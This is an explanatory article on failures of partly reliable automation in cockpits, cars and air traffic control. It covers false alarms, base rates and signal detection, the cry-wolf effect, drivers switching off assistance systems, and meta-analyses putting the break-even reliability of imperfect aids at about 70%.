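# Erratic, confusing and inefficient operation in partly reliable automation

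## What counts as a failure when nothing crashes

Partly reliable automation does a task in place of a person and usually does it correctly, but fails often enough for the people who work with it to notice. Aircraft autopilots, cockpit warning systems, driver assistance in cars, driverless taxis and AI coding tools all fit this description to some degree. Most of their failures injure nobody. For example, a car slows down on an empty road, an aircraft turns the wrong way over a checkpoint, or a driverless taxi waits at a junction until remote staff answer its query. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, covers such failures, and much of the early research on them comes from aviation and industrial plants.

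The subject includes warning devices as well as autopilots. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA memorandum on airline cockpits, treated both as automation. An autopilot takes over control of the aircraft while the pilot monitors it, and a stall warning takes over part of the monitoring when the pilot is flying.

### Reliability, misses and false alarms

Reliability is the share of occasions on which the automation responds correctly. Two kinds of error lower it. In a miss, the automation fails to warn or act when it should. In a false alarm, it warns or acts when nothing calls for it, as when a car brakes for a shadow.

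A reliability figure depends on which occasions its author counts. If a smoke detector samples the air once a minute in a house where nothing ever burns, and sounds once a week, it is right on just over 99.99% of the week's 10,080 samples. But it is wrong every time it sounds, and the household hears only the alarms.

### Who has to respond when a car's automation fails

What counts as a failure on the road depends on the level of driving automation. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that most of the field uses, defines six levels. Level 0 has no driving automation, and a Level 5 vehicle can drive itself on all roads and in all conditions. Levels 1 to 4 divide the work as follows.

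| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Drives and monitors |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed together | Drives and monitors throughout |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving within set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving within set conditions, and reaches a safe state without help | Rides as a passenger |

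Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is a Level 1 feature. ISO and SAE International (2021) give examples for the upper levels: a Level 3 feature might drive in heavy traffic on a freeway, and a Level 4 feature in a bounded area of a city centre. *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, states that at Level 3 the system drives, but "you must be available to take over upon request".

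A level describes each party's intended role in the design, whatever that party actually does. SAE points out that a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control engaged is still the driver. At Level 2, the driver is therefore supposed to catch everything the system misses, and experiments are needed to show whether drivers do. The levels also exclude automatic emergency braking and warnings, because these intervene only for a moment. A sudden stop for no reason may therefore come from a Level 1 or 2 cruise-control feature or from an emergency feature that has no level, and the driver may be unable to tell which.

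### Ten thousand failures for one crash

Suppose an automated system has to respond correctly 100 times an hour and does so 99% of the time. It then fails once an hour on average. If one failure in 10,000 ends in a crash, people will see 10,000 failures over 10,000 hours of operation for every crash. These numbers are invented, but they show why a system can be a constant nuisance to its users and still have few recorded accidents.

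The same system looks different to one user than to a large operator. Someone who uses it for an hour a day sees one failure a day and can expect a crash about once in 27 years. A company that runs 1,000 of these systems for ten hours a day averages 10,000 failures and one crash a day.

A percentage alone would have hidden all of this, because the number of failures depends equally on the number of demands.

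| Demands | 99% reliable | 99.9% reliable | 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | One failure in 100 days | One in 1,000 days | One in 10,000 days |
| 100 an hour | One an hour | One in 10 hours | One in 100 hours |
| 10,000 an hour | 100 an hour | 10 an hour | One an hour |

Demands also grow with the number of devices. Wiener and Curry reported 188 warning and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the Boeing 747. If each alert produced one false alarm per 1,000 flying hours (again an invented rate), a 707 crew would get a false alarm about every five hours and a 747 crew about every two.

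A failure rate is "moderate" here when failures are too frequent to ignore but too rare to keep an operator alert. At one failure an hour, for example, an operator sees eight in an eight-hour shift, which is enough to form a low opinion of the machine, but the time between failures is longer than a person can watch closely. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) drew on laboratory studies of vigilance to put that limit at about half an hour for even a highly motivated observer watching a display on which very little happens.

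Wiener and Curry had already suspected that equipment of intermediate reliability posed a particular problem. They reasoned that operators of very unreliable equipment expect malfunctions and become adept at handling them, while operators of very reliable equipment seldom need to detect a fault. An intermediate level "may be quite insidious" because it gives an impression of high reliability and leaves the operator unprepared. They had no measurements to support this and offered it as a plausible conjecture for researchers to test. No fixed percentage defines the intermediate range. A machine with 99% reliability can seem perfect for months if it is used once a day, but at 10,000 demands an hour it fails every 36 seconds, and nobody would leave it unwatched.

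The other invented number, one crash in 10,000 failures, is also somewhat suspect, because it depends both on the machine and on whether somebody notices the failure, understands it and has time to correct it.

### Erratic, confusing and inefficient results

Failures that stop short of an accident have three broad kinds of result, and a single event can show more than one of them.

An erratic result is an action or warning without cause. Examples include a car alarm that goes off when a lorry drives past and the unneeded braking, often called phantom braking, that Tesla drivers have complained of. Usually the result is only annoyance, but it can cause harm when the person acts as if the warning were real or reacts wrongly to the surprise. In 1976 the stall warning of a Texas International DC-9 went off as the aircraft reached about 150 knots on its take-off run at Denver. Airspeed and attitude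 were normal, but the crew believed the warning and abandoned the take-off. The aircraft overran the runway and was severely damaged, and some people were injured. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before, but Wiener and Curry, who described the case, thought the pilots still had little choice but to treat this one as real.

A worse case followed in 1979. The Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, had a device that sensed a loss of engine power after take-off and automatically turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag. It was meant to keep crews from shutting down the wrong engine in the rush. On a Swift Aire flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hose in the sensing mechanism set the device off on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, the aircraft ditched in the Pacific, and people died. Investigators later found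 that needless activations were not unusual on this type of aircraft. The earlier ones were also erratic results, but they were harmless because the crews responded differently.

A device can behave erratically and still be worth using. The ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are flying too close to terrain, drew frequent complaints about false alarms. But Wiener and Curry judged it very favourably on balance, because collisions with terrain had fallen dramatically after the US Congress mandated it in 1974.

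A confusing result leaves the operator unable to tell what the automation is doing or why. For example, a heating controller may show 21 degrees without making clear whether this is the room temperature or the target. The best-known form in aviation is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. The harm comes when the operator corrects a problem late or not at all. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. Despite an altitude alert, they did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was descending in a slow spiral, and they flew into the ground. A Pan American 707 had earlier lost 30,000 feet over the Atlantic after a similarly quiet disengagement, but its crew recovered.

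Bainbridge concluded from such cases that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She added that they often do not, because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault also hides it until the fault exceeds what the controller can correct.

A result is inefficient when the task takes longer or needs more people than it should. For example, a supermarket self-checkout may stop and wait for an assistant to confirm an item. In one of Wiener and Curry's cases, a crew typed a northern latitude into the navigation system when the aircraft was at a southern one. Neither the crew nor the system detected the error before take-off, and because nobody could reset the system in flight, the aircraft had to turn back, which was safe but expensive.

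Inefficiency leads to harm less directly, by adding to people's workload or by leading them to do without the automation. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid than without it, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had the extra work of checking the computer. Wiener and Curry noted that older autopilots rocked the wings uncomfortably when they tracked navigation stations on the ground, and that many airline pilots therefore left the feature off even on flights from coast to coast.

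### From cockpit reports to use, misuse, disuse and abuse

When microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of the cockpit, Wiener and Curry asked whether designers should. Part of their evidence was a handful of brief reports from a cockpit newsletter, which they called typical of flight crews' day-to-day problems. In one, a device for levelling off at a chosen altitude malfunctioned unnoticed, and the aircraft descended too far. In another, the pilot saw at once that the aircraft was turning the wrong way, but it turned more than 45 degrees before he acted. Wiener and Curry admitted that they could not tell how much of the fault lay in the hardware, how the crew had set it up, or what the crew expected it to do.

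Bainbridge moved the argument from single incidents to the operator's job. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, mostly monitoring and taking over when something goes wrong. But people are bad at monitoring, and the skills needed to take over fade without use. Taking over also requires a feel for the current state of the plant, which manual operators acquired by coming into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn. Bainbridge rejected the idea of making the automation fail more often on purpose to keep operators attentive, because they would then stop trusting the system. Frequent alarms do at least give operators practice, and she concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

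In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced terms for how people respond. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse means that designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on operators, whose role becomes a by-product of the automation.

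Their account of disuse applies most directly to moderate failure rates. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse and often occur because designers ignore the base rate, which is how often the condition the alarm is meant to detect is present. Later researchers distinguished compliance, which is acting on the automation's alerts, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well while it is silent. Misuse and disuse can distort both habits.

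### Failure without a broken part

This vocabulary describes people's behaviour and leaves open what should count as a failure of the automation. Skraaning and Jamieson, who work on experiments with nuclear control-room crews, took up the question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that experimenters had mostly reduced failure to one event, a sudden and unexplained loss of an automatic function, while airline accidents showed far more intricate patterns. They proposed to sort failures by mechanism:

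- In elementary automation failures, the automation loses a function, for example because its power supply or its hardware fails.
- In systemic automation failures, it keeps running, but on bad inputs, or outside the conditions for which engineers designed it, or in a way that masks a failing component.
- In human-automation interaction breakdowns, the design itself misleads the operator, for example through hidden modes of operation.

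A further group, human and organisational slips and misconceptions, includes switching the automation off by accident and sending operators to work without adequate training. Skraaning and Jamieson separated this group from the problems that automation itself causes.

The scheme's categories do not correspond to the three kinds of result. A faulty sensor, for instance, can make a system act without cause, confuse its operator and slow the work down. The choice of category can also influence whether attention falls on the crew or the design. Skraaning and Jamieson class the Eastern Airlines crash as a slip, specifically an inadvertent deactivation, while Wiener and Curry had put it under "failure to monitor". Both labels emphasise the crew's actions. But Wiener and Curry also complained of autopilots that disengage so gracefully that nobody notices, which suggests a problem with the design.

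Fifteen commentaries followed, and one of them tested the complaint that experiments study too narrow a range of failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed driving studies and classified 93 failure events using the scheme. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson report that 82 studies used interaction breakdowns, 22 used takeover scenarios that an elementary failure could have caused, and only two used systemic failures. These counts support the complaint that experiments cover too little of what happens in practice. But sudden loss of function was far from the only scenario, so the counts do not support the complaint in its original form, as Skraaning and Jamieson acknowledged.

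Other commentators disputed the framing. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argued that human factors should focus on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when the automation performs as designed and a safety event still results. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a different classification and observed that operators regard any loss of support or erroneous behaviour as a failure, whatever its technical origin. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to widen the concept to whole systems of multiple people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubted that the concept holds up as the system's boundaries expand, and worried that the wording could help others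 blame operators.

Skraaning and Jamieson reworded parts of the scheme in response to the point about blame, but they resisted widening what counts as a failure. They replied that experimenters can no longer agree on what they are testing if every unwelcome outcome counts as an automation failure. They conceded Endsley's more basic point that no body of evidence yet shows that their categories affect operators differently.

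None of the fifteen commentaries defended the usual laboratory practice, and Loft's included his own research in the criticism. In a typical experiment, participants encounter a fixed number of failures in random order, so they can learn only how often the automation fails. But the operators Loft had observed in aviation and defence learned the conditions under which it fails, and could predict when they would need to step in.

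## Why most alerts can be false, and how people respond

When a danger is rare, most alerts can be false even if the device is accurate. An extreme case is a smoke detector in a house that never has a fire, where every alert is false. Setting a device to catch nearly every real danger increases the proportion of false alerts. How much harm this does depends on how people respond. They may ignore the alerts, check each one or switch the device off, and the evidence on what they do differs between laboratories, control rooms and cars.

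### Evidence and threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical account of how to decide, from uncertain evidence, whether something is present. A car's forward collision warning, for example, measures the distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead and combines the measurements into a score for how dangerous the situation looks. Real dangers tend to score higher than harmless situations, but the scores overlap. A car slowing to turn into a side street can look, for a second or two, just like one stopping in the lane.

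The designer sets a threshold, and the device sounds an alert whenever the score exceeds it. Besides misses and false alarms, the device can produce hits, when it sounds for a real danger, and correct rejections, when it stays silent and there is no danger. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless occasions that trigger one. People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false, which can be many times larger.

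The table below shows the effect of moving the threshold. It assumes 100,000 occasions, of which 100 are dangerous, and scores that follow two bell curves of equal width with centres about four standard deviations apart. All these figures are invented.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the average harmless score) | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
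|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99 | 1 | 6,674 | 1.5% |
| 2.3 | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| 3.0 | 83 | 17 | 135 | 38% |
| 3.5 | 68 | 32 | 23 | 75% |

Lowering the threshold from 2.3 to 1.5 catches four more dangers but adds about 1,400 false alarms for each. Raising it to 3.5 removes nearly all the false alarms, but the device then misses almost a third of the dangers. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires better evidence from a sharper sensor or a better algorithm, which moves the two sets of scores further apart. The distance between their centres in standard deviations, written d′, measures how well a device or a person can tell danger from no danger.

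In driving, setting the alert threshold also means choosing how early to warn the driver. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a thesis on collision warnings, notes that an earlier alert gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor may have made an error or a real hazard may have gone away. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, make a similar distinction between random activations that the driver cannot interpret and alerts in situations that the algorithm classes as hazardous but the driver does not, such as the car turning into the side street.

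### The chance that an alert is true

With its threshold at 2.3, the invented device catches 95% of dangers and sounds on only 1% of harmless occasions. Those are good figures, and yet about 91% of its alerts are false. Bayes' formula gives the reason. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

chance that an alert is true = (*h* × *b*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

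With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this is

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 0.00095 / 0.01094 ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. In whole numbers, the 100 dangers produce 95 true alerts, while the 99,900 harmless occasions produce 999 false ones. The harmless occasions are so numerous that 1% of them outweighs nearly all of the dangers.

The device is right on 99% of occasions, and when it stays silent it is wrong only about once in 20,000 times. But the driver, like the household with the smoke detector, mostly notices the alerts.

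Even if the device caught every danger, the share of alerts that are true would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%, and so would using the original device where the danger is ten times as common. Alerts from the same device can therefore deserve much more trust on some roads than on others.

In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this reasoning to cars, when cheap and reliable radar was making collision warnings practical. Collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms would come before a real one, even with the sensitive systems and low false-alarm rates that they accepted engineers could achieve. Experience with other technologies had already shown that drivers dislike false warnings.

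### Where a careful designer puts the threshold

The best threshold depends on what the two errors cost. Let *p* be the chance, given the evidence, that the danger is real. Sounding the alert costs on average (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, and staying silent costs *p* times the cost of a miss. The alert is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

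The left-hand side is the odds that the danger is real. By Bayes' formula, these equal the odds before any evidence came in, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is with a danger present than without one. Rearranging gives the rule:

alert when likelihood ratio > odds against the event × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds against the event are 999 to 1. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, an alert would be worthwhile only when the evidence was at least 999 times as probable with danger present as without it. For the invented device, this puts the threshold at about 3.7. The device would then catch only 60 of the 100 dangers and give about ten false alarms in the 100,000 occasions.

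But a missed collision does far more harm than a needless beep. If it does 1,000 times as much, the required likelihood ratio falls to just under 1 and the threshold to about 2.0. The device then catches about 98 dangers and gives some 2,350 false alarms, so only 4% of its alerts are true. This setting is still much better than a threshold of 3.7. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the errors total about 4,700 units, compared with 40,000 at 3.7.

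With these costs, the rule calls for an alert whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1 in 1,000, so a designer who follows it expects most alerts to be false. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports that designers of aviation alerts have generally preferred low thresholds. Insurers have similar reasons to prefer them in cars. In CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems study shows*, Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for insurers, said that a car set up to intervene sooner is more insurable but more annoying to drive.

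The calculation assigns every false alarm a fixed penalty and assumes that somebody acts on every alert. If false alarms lead people to respond slowly, each one also makes the next true alert less useful, and the best threshold is higher than the simple rule suggests. How much higher depends on how people behave, which the mathematics cannot determine. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a paper on imperfect alerts, cites a related conclusion from a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, that a person and a device together may outperform the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

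### Compliance and reliance

Meyer, a researcher on warnings, introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance. A fully compliant operator drops other work as soon as an alert sounds, and a fully reliant one gives other work undivided attention while no alert is sounding. If the two habits are independent, false alarms should weaken only compliance and misses should weaken only reliance.

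Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often acted on alerts without checking when more of the alerts were true, and more often accepted silence without checking when silence was more often correct. They cross-checked more as either became less accurate. These results agree with Meyer's account but do not show whether false alarms also damage reliance.

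Wickens and colleagues tested the distinction on 39 student pilots who flew a simulated drone. The pilots steered it to its targets, searched a camera image for camouflaged objects on the ground and watched a set of gauges for system failures, which occurred ten times. One group had no aid for the gauges, and another had an auditory alert that was always right. The other two groups had an alert that was 60% reliable. For one group it gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and for the other it gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

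| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with errors mostly false alarms | Aid with errors mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of viewing time on the gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
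| Ground objects found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Much of this fits Meyer's account. Pilots whose aid tended to miss failures looked at the gauges as soon as the aid sounded, which is full compliance. But they also watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid, and they seem to have found fewer objects on the ground, although that difference was not statistically significant. Pilots whose aid tended to give false alarms took 16 seconds to look, although most of the alerts they heard were true. They then apparently spent about seven seconds longer than the perfect-aid group checking the alert.

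When the pilots were busy, both unreliable aids were worse than none. Their reliability was also below about 70%, the level below which, by a common estimate, such aids are not worth having. When the pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure, and all three aids made responses faster. The harm from false alarms in this experiment therefore depended heavily on how much else the pilots had to do.

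Unexpectedly, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid spent 11.3% of their viewing time on the gauges, about as much as pilots without an aid, even though they could nearly always trust its silence. False alarms seemed to have reduced reliance too, but the evidence was weak because there were only three or four errors per pilot.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley therefore designed an experiment with many more errors, which they reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) and published as a journal article the following year. They had 32 students keep a drifting ball centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each student did 20 practice trials and 80 that counted. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. A synthetic voice announced the failures for three of the four groups.

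Over the 80 trials, one of the two imperfect aids gave 40 true alerts, 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other gave 8 true alerts, 32 misses and no false alarms. Both were right 60% of the time, and the students knew which kind of error their aid would make. With the first aid, 56% of alerts were true and silence was always correct, while with the second, every alert was true and silence was correct 56% of the time.

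| Aid | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | Time to respond, all failures | Time to respond after a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| False alarms only | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Misses only | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

The false-alarm-prone aid made students slower and less accurate at the gauge than students who had no aid. The miss-prone aid had no significant effect on either measure, and when it did sound, students responded as fast as those with the perfect aid. They went along with only 5% of its misses, whereas students with the false-alarm-prone aid accepted 35% of its false alarms as real failures.

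Dixon and colleagues used the joystick task to answer the question of independence. They measured tracking only in the seconds before any failure or false alarm, when students with the false-alarm-prone aid could safely have ignored the gauge. But these students tracked significantly worse than those with the perfect aid, because they had stopped trusting the aid when it was silent as well as when it gave alerts. Their tracking error was also higher than that of the miss-prone group (243 against 182), but the difference was not statistically significant. False alarms thus clearly harmed gauge monitoring more than misses did, and harmed tracking at least as much.

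Dixon and colleagues gave three possible reasons. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may lower trust in the whole device. Students may also have glanced at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert faster, although their slow responses are evidence against this. Finally, the alerts themselves may have distracted people from tracking. This explanation is hard to dismiss because the false-alarm group heard 72 alerts in 80 trials, while the miss-prone group heard only eight.

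The groups were also small, with about eight students each, and real failures occurred in half of the trials. In most workplaces, real failures are rare, so there are few opportunities for a miss. The experiment is good evidence that false alarms do more damage than an equal number of misses. It doesn't show whether ten false alarms are worse than one miss, which is the kind of question a designer has to decide when setting a threshold. It also measured time and accuracy rather than the harm errors cause, and a single miss in an aircraft can be fatal.

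### Crying wolf and matching probabilities

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency of people who have heard many false alarms to respond slowly, or not at all, to a true one. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured this effect in 138 students who were doing a demanding task when the alarms sounded. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true.

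About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. Researchers call this probability matching. The rest answered all or none. The alarms also varied in urgency, which was signalled by colour and sound. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on the experiments, reports that urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

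Probability matching is less accurate than always choosing the response that is more often right. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true, that nobody can check them, and that missing a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If only 25% of alarms are true, ignoring them all is right 75% of the time, and matching is again right only 62.5% of the time. When missing an emergency is much worse than answering a false alarm, answering every alarm can be best even if only 25% are true.

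Later work suggests that matching may partly be a stage people pass through, or an effect of averaging. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students 100 short trials of steering a marker and searching photographs for threats. An aid announced "danger" or "safe", and was right in 70% of its danger alerts and 84% of its safe signals. The students could check the photographs by briefly leaving the steering task.

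In the first quarter of the trials, students followed an average of 29% of the danger alerts without checking. By the last quarter, the average had risen to 54%, closer to the true rate of 70%, but few individual students were near this average. About 15 of the 41 now followed more than 90% of the alerts unchecked, and about as many followed fewer than 10%.

Schuler and Yang call the low group's strategy extreme disuse. The label is a little harsh, because it would also cover a student who checked every alert. The high group's strategy had an obvious benefit. Over the session, students spent more time on steering and scored better at it, while their scores for finding threats stayed about the same.

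### Controllers who did not cry wolf

Air traffic control should be a good place to find the cry-wolf effect, because many of its alerts are unnecessary. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow, and a minimum safe altitude warning signals that an aircraft is too low. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of altitude warnings were unnecessary in US en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports. Near airports, the figures were 44% and 61%.

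The estimates are based partly on how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded, so they are difficult to use as evidence about crying wolf. A controller who does not respond may have correctly judged that no response was needed or may have stopped listening, and a count of missing responses does not distinguish between these cases.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 conflict alerts given to working controllers. They used recorded aircraft tracks to work out whether each alert was true, and whether and when the controller changed an aircraft's path. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. If controllers behaved like the students in the laboratory, those at the centres with the most false alerts should have responded most slowly and neglected the most true alerts.

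Air traffic control centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts or that responses came later. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) also found no link between a facility's false-alert rate and losses of separation in a conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

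This last finding probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory. Controllers watch the traffic anyway, so they usually already understand the situation when an alert comes. The drone pilots and students had to interrupt one task to find out what was happening in another. But the evidence for this explanation is mixed. When the paths of the two aircraft were hard to picture, controllers relied on the system more, as one would expect, but complied with it less.

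The study is the best field evidence against a general cry-wolf effect, but it compared only five facilities, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. Another limit is that about half of the alerts were true, compared with 9% in the worked example. Some sites have a far worse record. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, and experts classified 313 of them as false. The American result may not hold there.

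### Drivers who switch warnings off

A controller cannot easily turn off the conflict alert, but many drivers can silence a warning with a menu or button. The consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 UK car owners in January 2025 and found that 54% turned off at least one of five assistance features at least some of the time. Among users of each feature, 46% sometimes switched off speed assistance, 42% lane keeping and 34% emergency braking.

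False alerts were only part of the reason people turned these systems off. Most people who disabled speed assistance said they did not need it. Half of those who turned off lane keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting, complaints that could apply to correct warnings as well as false ones. Some complaints were about errors. One owner's car had displayed a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph zone and corrected her steering when she crossed the centre line to pass parked cars.

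The contrast between features is sharper among professional drivers. In a German survey of more than 500 truck drivers, 56% switched off lane keeping, 16% speed assistance and only 5% emergency braking (ETSC, *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey*, 2026). This order fits the idea that people switch off systems that often bother them, since lane keeping can act many times on one journey and emergency braking should act very rarely. But Trans.info, a transport news site, reports that the survey's main explanation was lack of training and uncertainty. About 32% of the drivers had received no instruction.

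Speed-limit warnings also show how an official accuracy figure can hide the errors that drivers notice. Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them* reports that official tests count the distance over which the car has the right limit, whereas Thatcham Research looked at the places where the limit changes. Suppose a car passes 20 changes of limit on a 100-mile trip and shows the old limit for a quarter of a mile after each. It would be wrong at every change but still have the right limit for 95% of the distance. Thatcham's chief executive said that drivers turn off a system that misreads limits or intervenes unexpectedly.

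Surveys depend on what drivers remember and choose to report. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, instead had observers check the settings of 2,384 vehicles brought in for service around Washington, DC. They included only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car. Lane systems were on in 87% of the vehicles, up from 51% in a similar study eight years earlier, according to *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which carried out both studies.

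Part of the increase in use came from the choice of vehicles. Mazdas and Volvos each made up about a third of the new sample, and their drivers mostly leave the lane systems on. But use also rose within Ford, Honda and Volvo, and stayed close to 100% at Mazda. Design probably contributed too. Systems that steer the car back were 54% more likely to be on than those that only warn, and systems with the switch in a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button. Hyundai and Kia, the two makers that still relied mainly on audible lane warnings, had the highest shares of systems switched off.

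Sound seems to matter for speed warnings too. Visual warnings were on in 70% of the vehicles that had them, but audible ones were on in only 14%. Some of this gap may come from drivers who never turned the sound on, rather than drivers who turned it off out of annoyance. A Mazda manual lists the speed warning as off by default, and only 2% of the Mazdas had the audible version on.

Some evidence suggests that drivers leave better systems on. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier IIHS study in which the lane systems with the highest rates of use also steered sooner and prevented more drifts out of the lane. In another study, drivers who thought their system detected lane lines consistently were more likely to say they would keep it on all the time. Neither study measured false alerts directly. Navarro and colleagues did vary them in a 2016 simulator experiment. Drivers found the lane warning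 more pleasant to use when it gave fewer false alerts, but this finding concerns their opinions, not whether they would have switched the warning off.

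## When checking the automation costs more than it saves

A driver can avoid a warning's errors by switching it off, but someone who keeps using an imperfect aid has to check it, and the checking can take more time and attention than the aid saves. The best-known estimate of the break-even reliability is 70%. That figure is an average over very different tasks, and a simple calculation shows that the break-even for a particular task can be far lower or higher.

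### Where the 70% figure comes from

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled experiments on diagnostic aids, which tell a person whether something is wrong. They reported using 20 studies, but *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, counts only 16 that met the entry conditions. Each experiment compared people who had an aid that sometimes made mistakes with people who had none. Those with the aid could always see the raw data, and they knew from training or instructions that the aid made errors.

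Wickens and Dixon scored each of the studies' 35 comparisons +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if it made no significant difference. A few comparisons from studies that tested several levels of reliability scored +2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores rose with reliability and crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

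This scoring is crude, because statistical significance depends on the number of participants. A large experiment can earn a +1 for a trivial benefit, while a small one gets 0 for a substantial benefit. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes, which divide the difference in average performance by the standard deviation. They dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work, added three others, and ended up with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line was

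effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 65%. They published the analysis as a conference paper the next year, *Meta-analysis of the Effect of Imperfect Alert Automation on System Performance*.

The second estimate is close to the first but very uncertain. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in effect size, and the 95% confidence interval for the crossover ran from 39% to 72%. If the crossover is at the lower end, an aid could be wrong more often than right and still help.

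The crossover estimate also depends almost entirely on two of the 12 studies, the only ones in which any aid made performance worse. Without them, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover. Both studies came from the same research group and used similar simulated flying tasks, and one was the joystick-and-gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

Aids with nearly the same reliability had very different effects. When participants had only a laboratory search task to do, an aid that was 67% reliable had effect sizes of about 3, where 0.8 counts as large. In a drone simulation with several tasks at once, aids that were 64% reliable had effect sizes between −0.4 and −0.8. An aid that was 78% reliable helped volunteers screen baggage, but one that was 80% reliable didn't help the drone operators.

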